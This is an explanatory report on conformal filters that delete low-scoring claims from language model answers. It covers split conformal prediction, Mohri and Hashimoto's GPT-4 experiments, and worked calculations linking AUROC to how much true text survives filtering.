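# Conformal filtering of language model claims, and how much hallucination scores can tell it

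## What a conformal guarantee says about a model's claims

Large language models write fluent answers that mix true and false statements. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true, or a statement that its given source doesn't support. A conformal filter is a statistical tool for removing hallucinations. It splits an answer into claims (single checkable statements), scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. The filter uses labelled data to set the threshold so that, with a probability the user picks in advance, no false claim remains. The mathematics comes from conformal prediction, a method from the late 1990s for guaranteeing an error rate on the output of any predictive model.

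A model asked about Marie Curie might answer, "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 prize in Chemistry. She co-discovered radium and uranium, and she died in Paris in 1934." Six of these eight claims are true, and the wording doesn't reveal which two are false. Curie did not co-discover uranium, which Martin Klaproth identified in 1789, and she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps, not in Paris.

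Real answers look much like this. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to break model-written biographies into claims of this size and check each one against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Excluding refusals, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies.

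A conformal filter deletes some claims from an answer, such as the one on Curie, so that the chance that the remaining text contains any false claim is at most α, the error level. This is stricter than promising that a certain share of claims is true on average, which would leave readers to guess which ones. Setting α to 0.1 allows up to one filtered answer in ten to keep a false claim.

### Split conformal prediction

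In 1998 Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, in *Learning by Transduction*, attached a confidence figure to each prediction of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, without assuming a known data distribution. Full conformal prediction refits the model for every possible label of every new case, which takes too much computation for a large model. In 2002 Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou developed a version that fits the model only once, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recount in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. This version, called split conformal prediction, is now the most common.

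A survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates conformal prediction with a model that reads a clinical report and gives a probability to each disease on a list. The procedure returns a set of diseases. The probability that this set contains the right one, called the coverage, should be at least 1 − α.

1. Set aside n reports with known diagnoses that the model never saw in training. They form the calibration set.
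2. Score each report: one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct disease. A high score means that the model was badly off.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new report, return every disease whose score (again, one minus its probability) does not exceed the threshold.

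The proof of the guarantee takes a few lines and doesn't depend on the quality of the model. It assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new example together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they aren't independent.

Let s be the score of the new report paired with its correct disease. The returned set contains the correct disease exactly when s is at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. Assuming for simplicity that there are no ties, exchangeability makes s equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks when ordered with the n calibration scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k was rounded up, this probability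 is at least 1 − α. The n + 1 counts the new example along with the calibration examples. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes the same correction by adding an infinite score to the calibration list before taking the quantile. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the procedure is hardly more cautious than it has to be.

For a filter on claims, each labelled answer contributes one number, the score of its highest-scoring false claim, and the threshold comes from the same rank. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the surviving claims as the prediction set. The sample size is therefore the number of answers rather than the number of claims. ChatGPT's biographies in the study by Min and colleagues had about 35 claims each, so fifty of them would contain about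 1,750 labelled claims but yield only fifty calibration scores.

The calibration labels must also not have been used to build the score. The simplest sufficient condition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is that the data used to build the score are independent of the calibration data and the test point. If a team tunes its claim score on fifty labelled answers and then calibrates on the same fifty, the proof no longer applies.

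### A calibration set of fifty

Let n = 50 and α = 0.1. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) is 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest of the fifty scores. This gives coverage of 46/51, or 0.902. The 45th would give 45/51, or 0.882, just short of the 0.9 target.

This 0.902 is an average over both the choice of new example and the choice of the fifty calibration examples. Anyone who runs the procedure has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives a threshold that is too lax. If the examples are independent and the scores continuous, the true coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vovk. Here l is 5, and Beta(46, 5) has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.04. About 43% of calibration sets of this size therefore leave the true coverage below 90%,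 about 11% below 85%, and about 2% below 80%. One cannot tell from the fifty scores alone which kind of set one has drawn.

A guarantee can instead apply to the single calibration set in use. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, the error rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this formula gives a loose bound of 0.25, while the exact Beta distribution gives about 0.15. Lowering the bound further takes more data. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly that number. Labeling every claim in that many examples is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, so 1,000 biographies would cost about $4,000 for one model and one kind of question.

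### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantees so far are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over all prompts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who meets a marginal guarantee because the predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, even though they are wrong for every patient under 25. Biographies could easily have a similar problem, because the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. Suppose four prompts in five concern well-known people, and 2.5% of the filtered answers about them still contain a false claim. Then 40% of the filtered answers about obscure people could contain one, and the overall error rate would still be 10%.

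Vovk showed that, without further assumptions, no useful guarantee can hold at every single prompt. When no exact input ever recurs, the data can't rule out that the present input is an exception, so the only way to guarantee coverage is to include nearly every label nearly every time. Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They found it nearly as impractical, because no method does essentially better than running the ordinary procedure at the much stricter error level αδ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that means aiming for 99.5% coverage.

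If groups are named in advance, one can calibrate separately within each group, and the rank argument then applies within it. This gives a guarantee conditional on the group, but each group needs its own calibration data. At α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so a claim filter deletes every claim for that group.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the data change. A threshold calibrated on questions about film stars has no guarantee on questions about minor politicians. Campos and colleagues call exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications, and they quote a bound by Rina Barber and others on the loss of coverage. The loss is at most a weighted sum of distances, one for each calibration example. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution changes when that example and the test example swap places. The bound is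 small when the shift is small, but someone who has only the calibration labels can't compute the distances, and so can't use the bound to correct the stated error level.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the output is useful. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the procedure returns a random selection of labels large enough to reach the target. With such scores, a claim filter returns an empty or nearly empty answer, which counts as factual because it asserts nothing.

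The proof behind a conformal guarantee concerns claims labelled false, so a 90% guarantee is a guarantee of agreement with the labels, whatever rule produced them. *FActScore* counted a claim as supported if English Wikipedia backed it. Two annotators agreed on between 88% and 96% of the labels, depending on the model. *FActScore* also rechecked thirty "unsupported" claims from the search engine PerplexityAI and found that three were annotators' mistakes and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia.

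### Why not list the acceptable answers?

Classical conformal prediction returns a set of answers. Methods for free text delete claims instead, because the possible answers are too many to list. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens, including a great many paraphrases of any correct answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that any text can be scored, but nobody can write out all the texts that fall under a threshold, or describe them compactly in the way that two numbers describe an interval.

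*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to get round this by sampling. Its procedure draws answers from the model one at a time and discards any that the model gave too low a likelihood or that overlap too much with an answer already in the set. It stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after twenty draws. In a simplified case where each draw independently has a 0.3 probability of being acceptable, seven draws would bring the chance of having no acceptable answer below 0.1.

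Nobody knows that probability in practice, so the three thresholds (for likelihood, overlap and stopping) have to come from calibration. For each combination of thresholds, the procedure counts the calibration prompts that end up without an acceptable answer. It then tests the hypothesis that the true failure rate exceeds a tolerance ε, correcting for multiple tests. Among the combinations for which the test rejects this hypothesis, it chooses one that gives small sets and wastes few draws. If there are none, the procedure abstains and withholds the whole answer. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts will receive a set containing at least one acceptable answer.

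Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeller assigned it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report; a summary needed enough word overlap with a human one; a trivia answer had to match the reference exactly. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate stayed within the tolerance. On trivia, scoring sets by the model's own likelihoods instead of by the number of draws made them less than half as large, averaged over tolerances.

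This guarantee is valid but awkward to use. The reader knows that the set probably contains an acceptable answer but not which one it is, and the other answers may be full of hallucinations. Coverage is also limited by what the model can produce. If a few samples include a correct answer on only 60–70% of prompts, no method of selecting among them will reach 90% coverage. Noorani and colleagues restore coverage by adding a special label, "everything else", which is always safe to include but gives the reader no information.

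Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate this limit by counting the calibration prompts for which none of the sampled answers is right and dividing by n + 1. Across six datasets and five models, coverage typically missed its target when the requested error level was below the estimated limit, and met it when the level was above. Changing the components of their reliability score barely affected coverage but noticeably changed the size of the sets. The proof would lead one to expect this, because calibration secures the error rate and the score determines how large the sets must be to achieve it.

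A second procedure by Quach and colleagues is closer to a claim filter. It splits the sampled reports and summaries into sentences and keeps those whose confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold, so that with high probability every sentence kept is correct. A sentence counted as correct if it shared enough words with a sentence in a human-written reference, so a sentence with one wrong word could pass. Filtering can make the error rate as low as required by deleting more sentences, whereas the error rate of sampled sets has a floor because the model may never produce the right answer.

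### Measuring what survives

We therefore need to know how much text remains after filtering. Retention is the share of claims that survive the filter, measured over either all claims or only the true ones. The table shows the eight claims about Curie with invented scores and a threshold of 0.70. A higher score is supposed to indicate that a claim is true.

| Claim | Truth | Score | At threshold 0.70 |
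|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in Warsaw | true | 0.95 | kept |
| Co-discovered radium | true | 0.92 | kept |
| Shared the 1903 physics prize | true | 0.90 | kept |
| Moved to Paris in 1891 | true | 0.84 | kept |
| Died in Paris | false | 0.78 | kept |
| Won the 1911 chemistry prize | true | 0.71 | kept |
| Died in 1934 | true | 0.60 | deleted |
| Co-discovered uranium | false | 0.40 | deleted |

Six of the eight claims survive, a retention of 75%. Counting true claims only, it is five of six, or 83%.

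The false positive rate is the share of negatives that a procedure wrongly treats as positives, so it depends on which claims count as positive. A claim filter looks for true claims, so its false positives are the false claims it lets through. Here it lets through one of two, or 50%. A hallucination detector looks for false claims. If it uses the same scores and flags everything below the same cutoff of 0.70, its false positives are the true claims it flags, one of six here, or 17%.

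A score is informative if its distribution differs between true and false claims. The usual summary of this difference is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Six true and two false claims make twelve pairs of one true and one false claim. Four of the true claims score above the false claim about Paris, and all six score above the false claim about uranium, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

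A high AUROC doesn't determine how many true claims a filter can keep. Removing every false claim from this answer requires a threshold above 0.78, which leaves four true claims. If both false claims had scored 0.65, the AUROC would still be 10/12, but the filter could keep five true claims. AUROC averages over all pairs of one true and one false claim, whereas the filter's threshold has to exceed the highest score among the false claims.

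## The first claim filter: GPT-4 answers in 2024

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) built a conformal filter that works on individual claims and tested it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Correctness as coverage

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but the second does not entail the first. Mohri and Hashimoto call an answer correct if a reference, written y\*, entails it. The reference can be a correct sample answer to the question, or as broad as every fact a person could find through Google. A claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts therefore counts as incorrect.

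For any answer y, let E(y) be its entailment set, the set of all statements that entail y. The answer is correct if the reference y\* entails it, which is the same as y\* belonging to E(y). So if conformal prediction returns a set that is the entailment set of some answer, that set contains y\* with probability at least 1 − α, and the answer is correct with the same probability. Nobody has to write the set out, because the answer defines it.

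Their example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, with the reference "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". Suppose that a model can give three answers, each vaguer than the last (the wording here is invented):

1. He was born in Louisville, Kentucky.
2. He was born in Kentucky.
3. An empty answer.

The first answer's entailment set contains only statements that put the birth in Louisville, so it doesn't contain the reference. The second answer's set contains every statement that puts the birth anywhere in Kentucky, including the reference. The empty answer asserts nothing, so every statement entails it and its set contains every statement. Vaguer answers have larger entailment sets, so they are safer. If thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 select these three answers in order, the lowest safe threshold is 2, as it is in Mohri and Hashimoto's own version.

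The closest earlier method that Mohri and Hashimoto know of, by Angelopoulos and others, classifies items using a tree of labels. When it is unsure, it falls back from a narrow label to a broader one, such as from "spaniel" to "dog". Free text has no ready-made tree, so Mohri and Hashimoto make answers vaguer by deleting claims.

### The back-off algorithm

They use the term "back-off function" for any rule that makes an answer less specific as a threshold rises. When the rule is to delete claims, the procedure works as follows.

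1. Have GPT-4 answer each calibration prompt, then have it split each answer into small, independent claims.
2. Give every claim a score.
3. Label every claim. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which every setting is safe, meaning that no false claim survives. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim. An answer without false claims gets the lowest threshold available.
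4. Sort these n numbers and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the filter's threshold.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, and delete the claims that score below the threshold.
6. Have GPT-4 merge the remaining claims into readable prose.

In a calibration set, the Marie Curie answer from the previous section would contribute 0.78, the score of the false claim that she died in Paris. If it were instead a new answer, and calibration had produced a threshold of 0.85, the filter would keep the three claims that she grew up in Warsaw, co-discovered radium and shared the 1903 physics prize. It would delete both false claims and three true ones.

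Step 3 requires every higher threshold to be safe as well, because a language model writes the shortened versions and could introduce an error into a version that should be safer than the one before. Formally, the score of a calibration example is r(x, y\*) = inf{t : y\* ∈ E(F_j(x)) for all j ≥ t}, where F_j(x) is the answer to prompt x after backing off to threshold j.

Labelling each claim once is enough only if merging neither adds nor removes claims, so that the merged text is correct exactly when every claim in it is. Without this assumption, someone has to check the merged text at each threshold where it changes, and Mohri and Hashimoto give a version of the algorithm for that case. Their prompts told GPT-4 to add nothing when merging, but it sometimes did. When asked who acts in *Fast and Furious*, GPT-4 gave a numbered cast list, and the filtered version opened by saying that the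 franchise has a "star-studded cast", which the original answer did not mention. That addition is harmless, but a false claim could be added in the same way without being scored.

### Theorem 4.1

The guarantee is Theorem 4.1 in the preprint and Theorem 3.1 in the conference version. It assumes that the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, that no two calibration scores are equal, and that the back-off function gives an empty answer at its highest threshold. Then, for any α between 1/(n + 1) and 1,

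P(the reference entails the filtered answer) ≥ 1 − α.

If the entailment sets are also nested, so that each higher threshold gives a set containing the previous one, the same probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound follows from the rank argument for split conformal prediction. With probability at least 1 − α, the new answer's lowest safe threshold is at or below the calibrated one, and whenever that happens the filtered answer is correct. The upper bound also needs the converse, that the filtered answer is correct only when that happens. Without nesting, the calibrated threshold might be safe even though some higher one isn't, and the filter would then be correct more often than the upper bound allows. Deleting claims gives nested sets if merging is faithful, because an answer with fewer claims is entailed by at least as many statements.

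The theorem can be satisfied for any model because the filter can return an empty answer. Every reference entails the empty answer, so each calibration example has a safe threshold, however bad the model or its scores. If the vaguest available answer still asserted something, it could be false, and a prompt on which every version was false would have no safe threshold. However, the threshold may be so high that the filter returns nothing, as Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge.

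The number of labelled answers sets the lower limit on α. With 25 answers the smallest α is 1/26, or about 3.8%, and with 50 it is about 2%. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 labelled answers, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. At the smallest α, the threshold equals the largest of the n calibration scores, so a single calibration answer containing a false claim with a high confidence score determines how much the filter deletes from every future answer.

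The condition that no two scores are equal also matters in practice, because the filter keeps every claim that scores at or above the threshold, including a false claim whose score exactly equals it. Scores that are counts take few distinct values and often tie, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a little random noise to every score.

### Five claim scores

Mohri and Hashimoto compared five ways of scoring claims.

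| Score | How it rates a claim |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws a number from a normal distribution, regardless of the claim |
| Ordinal | Ranks claims by position, with the first claim in the answer highest |
| Self-evaluation | Asks GPT-4 for its confidence in the claim, from 0 to 1 |
| Frequency | Compares the claim with five newly sampled answers to the same prompt |
| Oracle | Gives 1 to true claims and 0 to all others, using the human labels |

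The random and ordinal scores are baselines. The oracle score uses the labels, which a filter is supposed to work without, so it only shows the best result any score could achieve.

For self-evaluation, GPT-4 splits the answer into claims and rates each one in the same step. In the prompt's scale, a 1 is an obvious fact, such as that the earth is round, and a 0 is something very obscure, such as the birthday of a little-known person. GPT-4 is therefore rating how widely known a fact is as much as whether it got the fact right. These are related because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, but a correct birthday for a little-known person will still tend to get a low score.

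The frequency score assumes that a correct claim is more likely than an invented one to recur when the model answers the same question again. GPT-4 writes five more answers at temperature 1.0, a setting that lets its wording and content vary. It then judges whether each answer supports the claim (+1), contradicts it (−1) or is unrelated to it (0). An invented birth date that changes with each answer scores low, but a mistake repeated in every answer scores as high as a fact. Self-evaluation breaks ties. One filtered answer takes thirteen calls to GPT-4: one to write it, one to split it into claims and rate them, ten to sample and compare the other answers, and one to merge the remaining claims.

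Mohri and Hashimoto report reasonable trade-offs between factuality and retention for both scores that use GPT-4's own judgement. Frequency did particularly well, and their main results use it. They also tried replacing each score with its rank within the answer, which makes the filter delete a similar percentage from every answer. This reduced the variation between answers, but the filter deleted slightly more on average.

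### Fifty answers per dataset

Mohri and Hashimoto experimented with three kinds of question. They asked GPT-4 for biographies of people named in the *FActScore* dataset of Min and colleagues. They also used Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, and let GPT-4 answer at any length. The third kind came from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, where the claims are the steps of a solution.

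Mohri and Hashimoto used the first 50 prompts from each dataset, 150 in all, and labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by crowd workers. They checked each claim with Google and labelled it factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They counted factual and subjective claims as correct, and unverifiable and false claims as incorrect. Their results on biographies aren't directly comparable with those of Min and colleagues, whose annotators checked claims only against Wikipedia. Mohri and Hashimoto finished labelling before they ran any experiments, so the performance of the scores could not have influenced the labels.

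To test the guarantee, they randomly split each dataset into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, calibrated the filter on the first half, and measured how many of the filtered test answers had no incorrect claims. They repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the measured factuality was close to the target on all three datasets, except when the target was below the factuality of GPT-4's unfiltered answers. In those cases, it stayed at or above the unfiltered level.

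The close match is good evidence that the code works, but weak evidence that the guarantee would hold in use. Random halves of one fixed pool are exchangeable by construction, so the theorem's main assumption could not fail here. With 25 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 21st smallest score, and the average should come out at 21/26, or 81%, whatever the questions are about. The assumption could fail in use, because prompts from actual users might differ from the first 50 in a dataset. A filter that is right on average can also be much less reliable on some topics than on others, a problem later work tried to correct.

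Measured factuality varied more across individual splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With a target of 80%, results near 70% or 90% would not be unusual. Part of this variation comes from testing on only 25 answers, and the rest from calibrating on only 25.

### How much survived

To measure retention, Mohri and Hashimoto held out one answer at a time, calibrated on the other 49, and recorded the share of claims that the filter removed from the held-out answer. The table gives their main results for the frequency score.

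| Dataset | Answers with no incorrect claim, unfiltered | Filtered | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* biographies | 30% | 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | about a tenth, for a gain of 15 points |

These figures are approximate. The paper's introduction gives 30% as the starting point for biographies, while the results section gives about 25%. For MATH, removing a tenth of the claims corresponds to an increase of about 15 percentage points, to roughly 90%, and reaching 95% can only have meant removing more. Each dataset has 50 answers, so each answer counts for two percentage points, and the difference between 93% and 95% is one answer.

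Few biographies are fully correct before filtering because one false claim makes the whole answer incorrect. If a biography has ten claims, each independently true with probability 0.87, all ten will be true only about a quarter of the time. If 13% of claims are false, a filter that deletes half of all claims must also delete at least 37 of every 87 true ones, or 43%. In practice, a model's errors cluster on obscure people. For the same share of fully correct answers, clustering implies more false claims overall, so the real loss of true claims may have been smaller. Mohri and Hashimoto report removals as a share of all claims, so their figures don't show how many of the deleted claims were true.

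At α = 0.2, the filter removed around half of the claims in most biographies, so it did more than withhold difficult answers whole. A system that can only accept or reject whole answers would have removed either all of a biography's claims or none of them.

A weaker guarantee requires only that at least a fraction a of the surviving claims be correct, and calibration works the same way. Mohri and Hashimoto set a to 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for MATH. They found that the filter then deleted fewer claims, but describe the gain as small. Only the lower bound of the theorem carries over, because deleting a true claim can lower the fraction that is correct. For example, an answer with three true claims out of four passes at a = 0.7, but it fails if the filter removes a true claim and leaves two out of three.

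### What the filtered answers look like

The filter removed very different amounts of text in the published examples. It removed the date and place of birth and the award nominations from GPT-4's paragraph on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. It reduced a paragraph on the architect Zelma Wilson to the statement that she was an American architect. It removed every claim about the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the merging step produced a sentence expressing uncertainty and recommending a search engine. Such a reply counts as factual in the results.

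Some surviving claims contain very little information. GPT-4 answered in one sentence when asked where the basketball player Donovan Mitchell was picked in the draft. The filtered version added that Mitchell "is a person", presumably because GPT-4 had listed this as a separate claim when splitting the answer. This claim counts as much toward retention as the draft position does, so splitting answers more finely can raise the percentage without giving the reader more information.

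In mathematics, the filter sometimes left a useful partial solution. One problem was to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 evaluated i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i and gave the total as 3i. The filter removed the faulty step and the total, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i for the reader to finish.

Filtering worked less well on another example, which asks for the sum of all integers x with |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The solutions are −8 and −7, which add up to −15, but GPT-4 gave −7 and 7. Filtering removed the claim that these are the solutions but kept the final statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0. That statement is true, but it is misleading at the end of a solution, where readers expect the answer. This is an early example of the problem with deleting steps from an argument.

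Deletion also can't replace a claim with a vaguer one, as the Lincoln example does. If a model's only claim is that Lincoln was born in Louisville, the filter can keep or delete it, but can't change it to "Kentucky". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) raise this objection in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* and rewrite claims instead. They sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and build nested sets, starting from the most frequent answer and adding the ones closest to it. A language model then describes each set in a single vaguer claim. For the largest city in the United States, a model that favours Los Angeles but also produces New York might answer "a coastal city". They use labelled questions to calibrate how vague the claims should be. The result is closer to the original idea of backing off, but the new claim may be too vague to answer the question.

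### Larger tests and newer models

Mohri and Hashimoto ran their prompts between mid-December 2023 and mid-January 2024, so the percentages describe GPT-4 as it was then. The theorem applies to any later model, but anyone who changes the model has to recalibrate the threshold, because a newer model makes different mistakes and gives its claims different scores.

Later studies have used much larger test sets. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) used 2,000 medical answers containing 33,833 claims, with 1,500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, so the estimates are more precise but rest on less careful labelling. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) returned to biographies and mathematics with a method that favours high-scoring claims during generation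 instead of deleting claims afterwards. Its answers stayed close to the requested factuality level and were more useful than those produced by filtering finished text, especially where claims depended on one another.

A filter doesn't necessarily keep more of a newer model's answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers that GPT-6 Luna wrote after searching Wikipedia, using 60 prompts from each of three datasets. On Natural Questions, 65% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. With a target of 90%, the filter kept 36% of claims on average and left 49% of answers empty. Of the answers that still contained claims, 85% were fully supported, and the total reaches about 92% only if the empty answers count as correct. In 2024, GPT-4 had reached 93% on questions from the same dataset with about three quarters of its claims kept. The two experiments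 differ in many ways besides the model, including how questions were selected and how the data were labelled, which GPT-6 Luna did itself in the newer study. Rehman and Yeh also used a different claim score, which measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved passages and how closely those passages match the search queries.

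## A worked calculation: filtering with an uninformative score

The guarantee that Mohri and Hashimoto proved holds for any claim score, even a random one, but the score determines how much text survives filtering. A simple mathematical model, made up for this report, illustrates the size of this effect. It assumes that every answer has k claims, that each claim is true with probability p independently of the others, and that the calibration set is large enough to fix the threshold exactly.

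### How many false claims may pass

Suppose that a share f of all false claims score above the threshold. A claim spoils the filtered answer if it is false and also passes, which has probability (1 − p)f. The filtered answer is clean, meaning free of false claims, if none of its k claims does this. The probability of that is (1 − (1 − p)f)^k. Requiring it to be at least 1 − α and solving for f gives

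f ≤ (1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)) / (1 − p).

Calibration finds the threshold that just meets this limit, without anyone having to know p or k.

With ten claims per answer, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, an average answer has two false claims, and only 0.8^10, or 10.7%, of unfiltered answers have none. To raise that share to 90%, each claim must avoid being both false and kept with probability at least 0.98952, the tenth root of 0.9. So f can be at most 0.01048/0.2, or 5.2%, which means the filter has to delete about 95% of all false claims.

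As a simpler approximation, f is roughly 0.105 divided by the average number of false claims in an unfiltered answer. The 0.105 is −ln(0.9), approximately the average number of false claims per filtered answer that a 90% guarantee allows.

### A random score

A random score has the same distribution for true and false claims. A threshold that keeps 5.2% of the false claims therefore also keeps 5.2% of the true ones, and a ten-claim answer retains about half a claim on average. The filter removes all ten claims with probability (1 − 0.052)^10, or about 59%.

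The 90% guarantee still holds, but mostly because empty answers count as clean. Rehman and Yeh write the probability of a clean answer as the probability that an answer is empty, plus the probability that it isn't empty times the probability that a non-empty answer is clean. In this example, that is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.76, or about 0.90, so only 76% of the answers that still contain a claim are clean. A single claim picked from an unfiltered answer would be correct slightly more often, 80% of the time, because some of the filtered answers keep two or more claims. Rehman and Yeh's own filter, at a stricter target of 95%, left 83% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions empty.

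Because the score doesn't separate true claims from false ones, each claim the filter keeps has a 20% chance of being false, which is twice the permitted error. With any calibration method, the filter can get the error below 10% only by returning nothing most of the time.

A constant score, which gives every claim the same number, is even worse. If the filter keeps claims that tie with the threshold, it keeps every claim and breaks the guarantee. If it deletes them, the guarantee holds but every answer is empty. Adding random noise to break the ties makes the score random.

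Some real scores are almost this uninformative. *D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting wrong answers. On a set of science theorems, the probabilities that one seven-billion-parameter model gave its own words had an AUROC of 0.497.

### Retention is a point on the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold lets through more true claims and more false ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true claims kept against the share of false claims kept. Calibration fixes the share of false claims kept at f, and the height of the curve at f is the share of true claims kept. For a random score the curve is the diagonal, so both shares equal f, which is 5.2% here.

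To calculate retention for better scores, suppose that the scores of true claims and of false claims follow normal distributions with the same spread and with means d standard deviations apart. Then the AUROC is Φ(d/√2) and the retention of true claims is Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an AUROC of 0.9, d is 1.81. With f = 0.052, Φ⁻¹(f) is −1.62, so retention is Φ(0.19), or 58%. The table repeats this calculation for other AUROCs, again with ten claims, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1.

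| AUROC | True claims kept | Empty answers | Non-empty answers that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 58% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 38% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 4% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 76% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% | under 0.1% | 90% |

An AUROC of 0.9 would be a good result for a hallucination detector, but filtering with such a detector still deletes 42% of the true claims. As AUROC rises, empty answers become rare long before deletions do. At 0.8, only 4% of answers are empty, but the filter deletes two thirds of the true claims.

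We can run the same formulas backwards to estimate the AUROC of the frequency score that Mohri and Hashimoto used to filter GPT-4's biographies. Their filtering raised the share of clean answers from about 25% to 80% and kept about half of all claims. A score with an AUROC of about 0.78 would produce these figures if each biography had ten independent claims, or about 0.77 if each had twenty. The estimate is rough because the errors in real biographies aren't independent, but it suggests that the frequency score was useful but far from perfect.

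In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) describe existing claim scores as only weakly correlated with the truth. On medical questions, replacing the frequency score with a better one raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at the same error level of 0.1.

Rescaling a score doesn't help, because the ROC curve depends only on how the score ranks the claims. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking claims by their likelihood ratio gives the greatest possible height at every f. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the available evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) contains a parallel result for the related task of selecting items while limiting the expected share of wrong selections. Its procedure finds as many correct items as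 possible in large samples, provided that its statistical model is right.

A small calibration set makes retention less predictable. With fifty calibration answers, true coverage falls between 85% and 95% about four times out of five. With an AUROC of 0.9, the filter keeps 66% of true claims at 85% coverage and 45% at 95%, so the higher retention comes from missing the 90% target.

### Why the low end of the curve matters more than AUROC

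The area under the curve is its average height over all f from 0 to 1, while the filter in this example uses only the height at f = 5.2%. Two invented scores show how much these two heights can differ.

- Ten percent of false claims score above every true claim, and the other false claims score below every true claim. The AUROC is 0.9. To get f down to 5.2%, the threshold has to rise into the group of high-scoring false claims, so the filter keeps no true claims at all.
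- Ninety percent of true claims score above every false claim, and the rest score below every false claim. The AUROC is again 0.9, but the filter keeps 90% of the true claims.

The frequency score is vulnerable to the first pattern because it doesn't distinguish a mistake that the model always repeats from a fact. A few such mistakes can raise the threshold for every answer.

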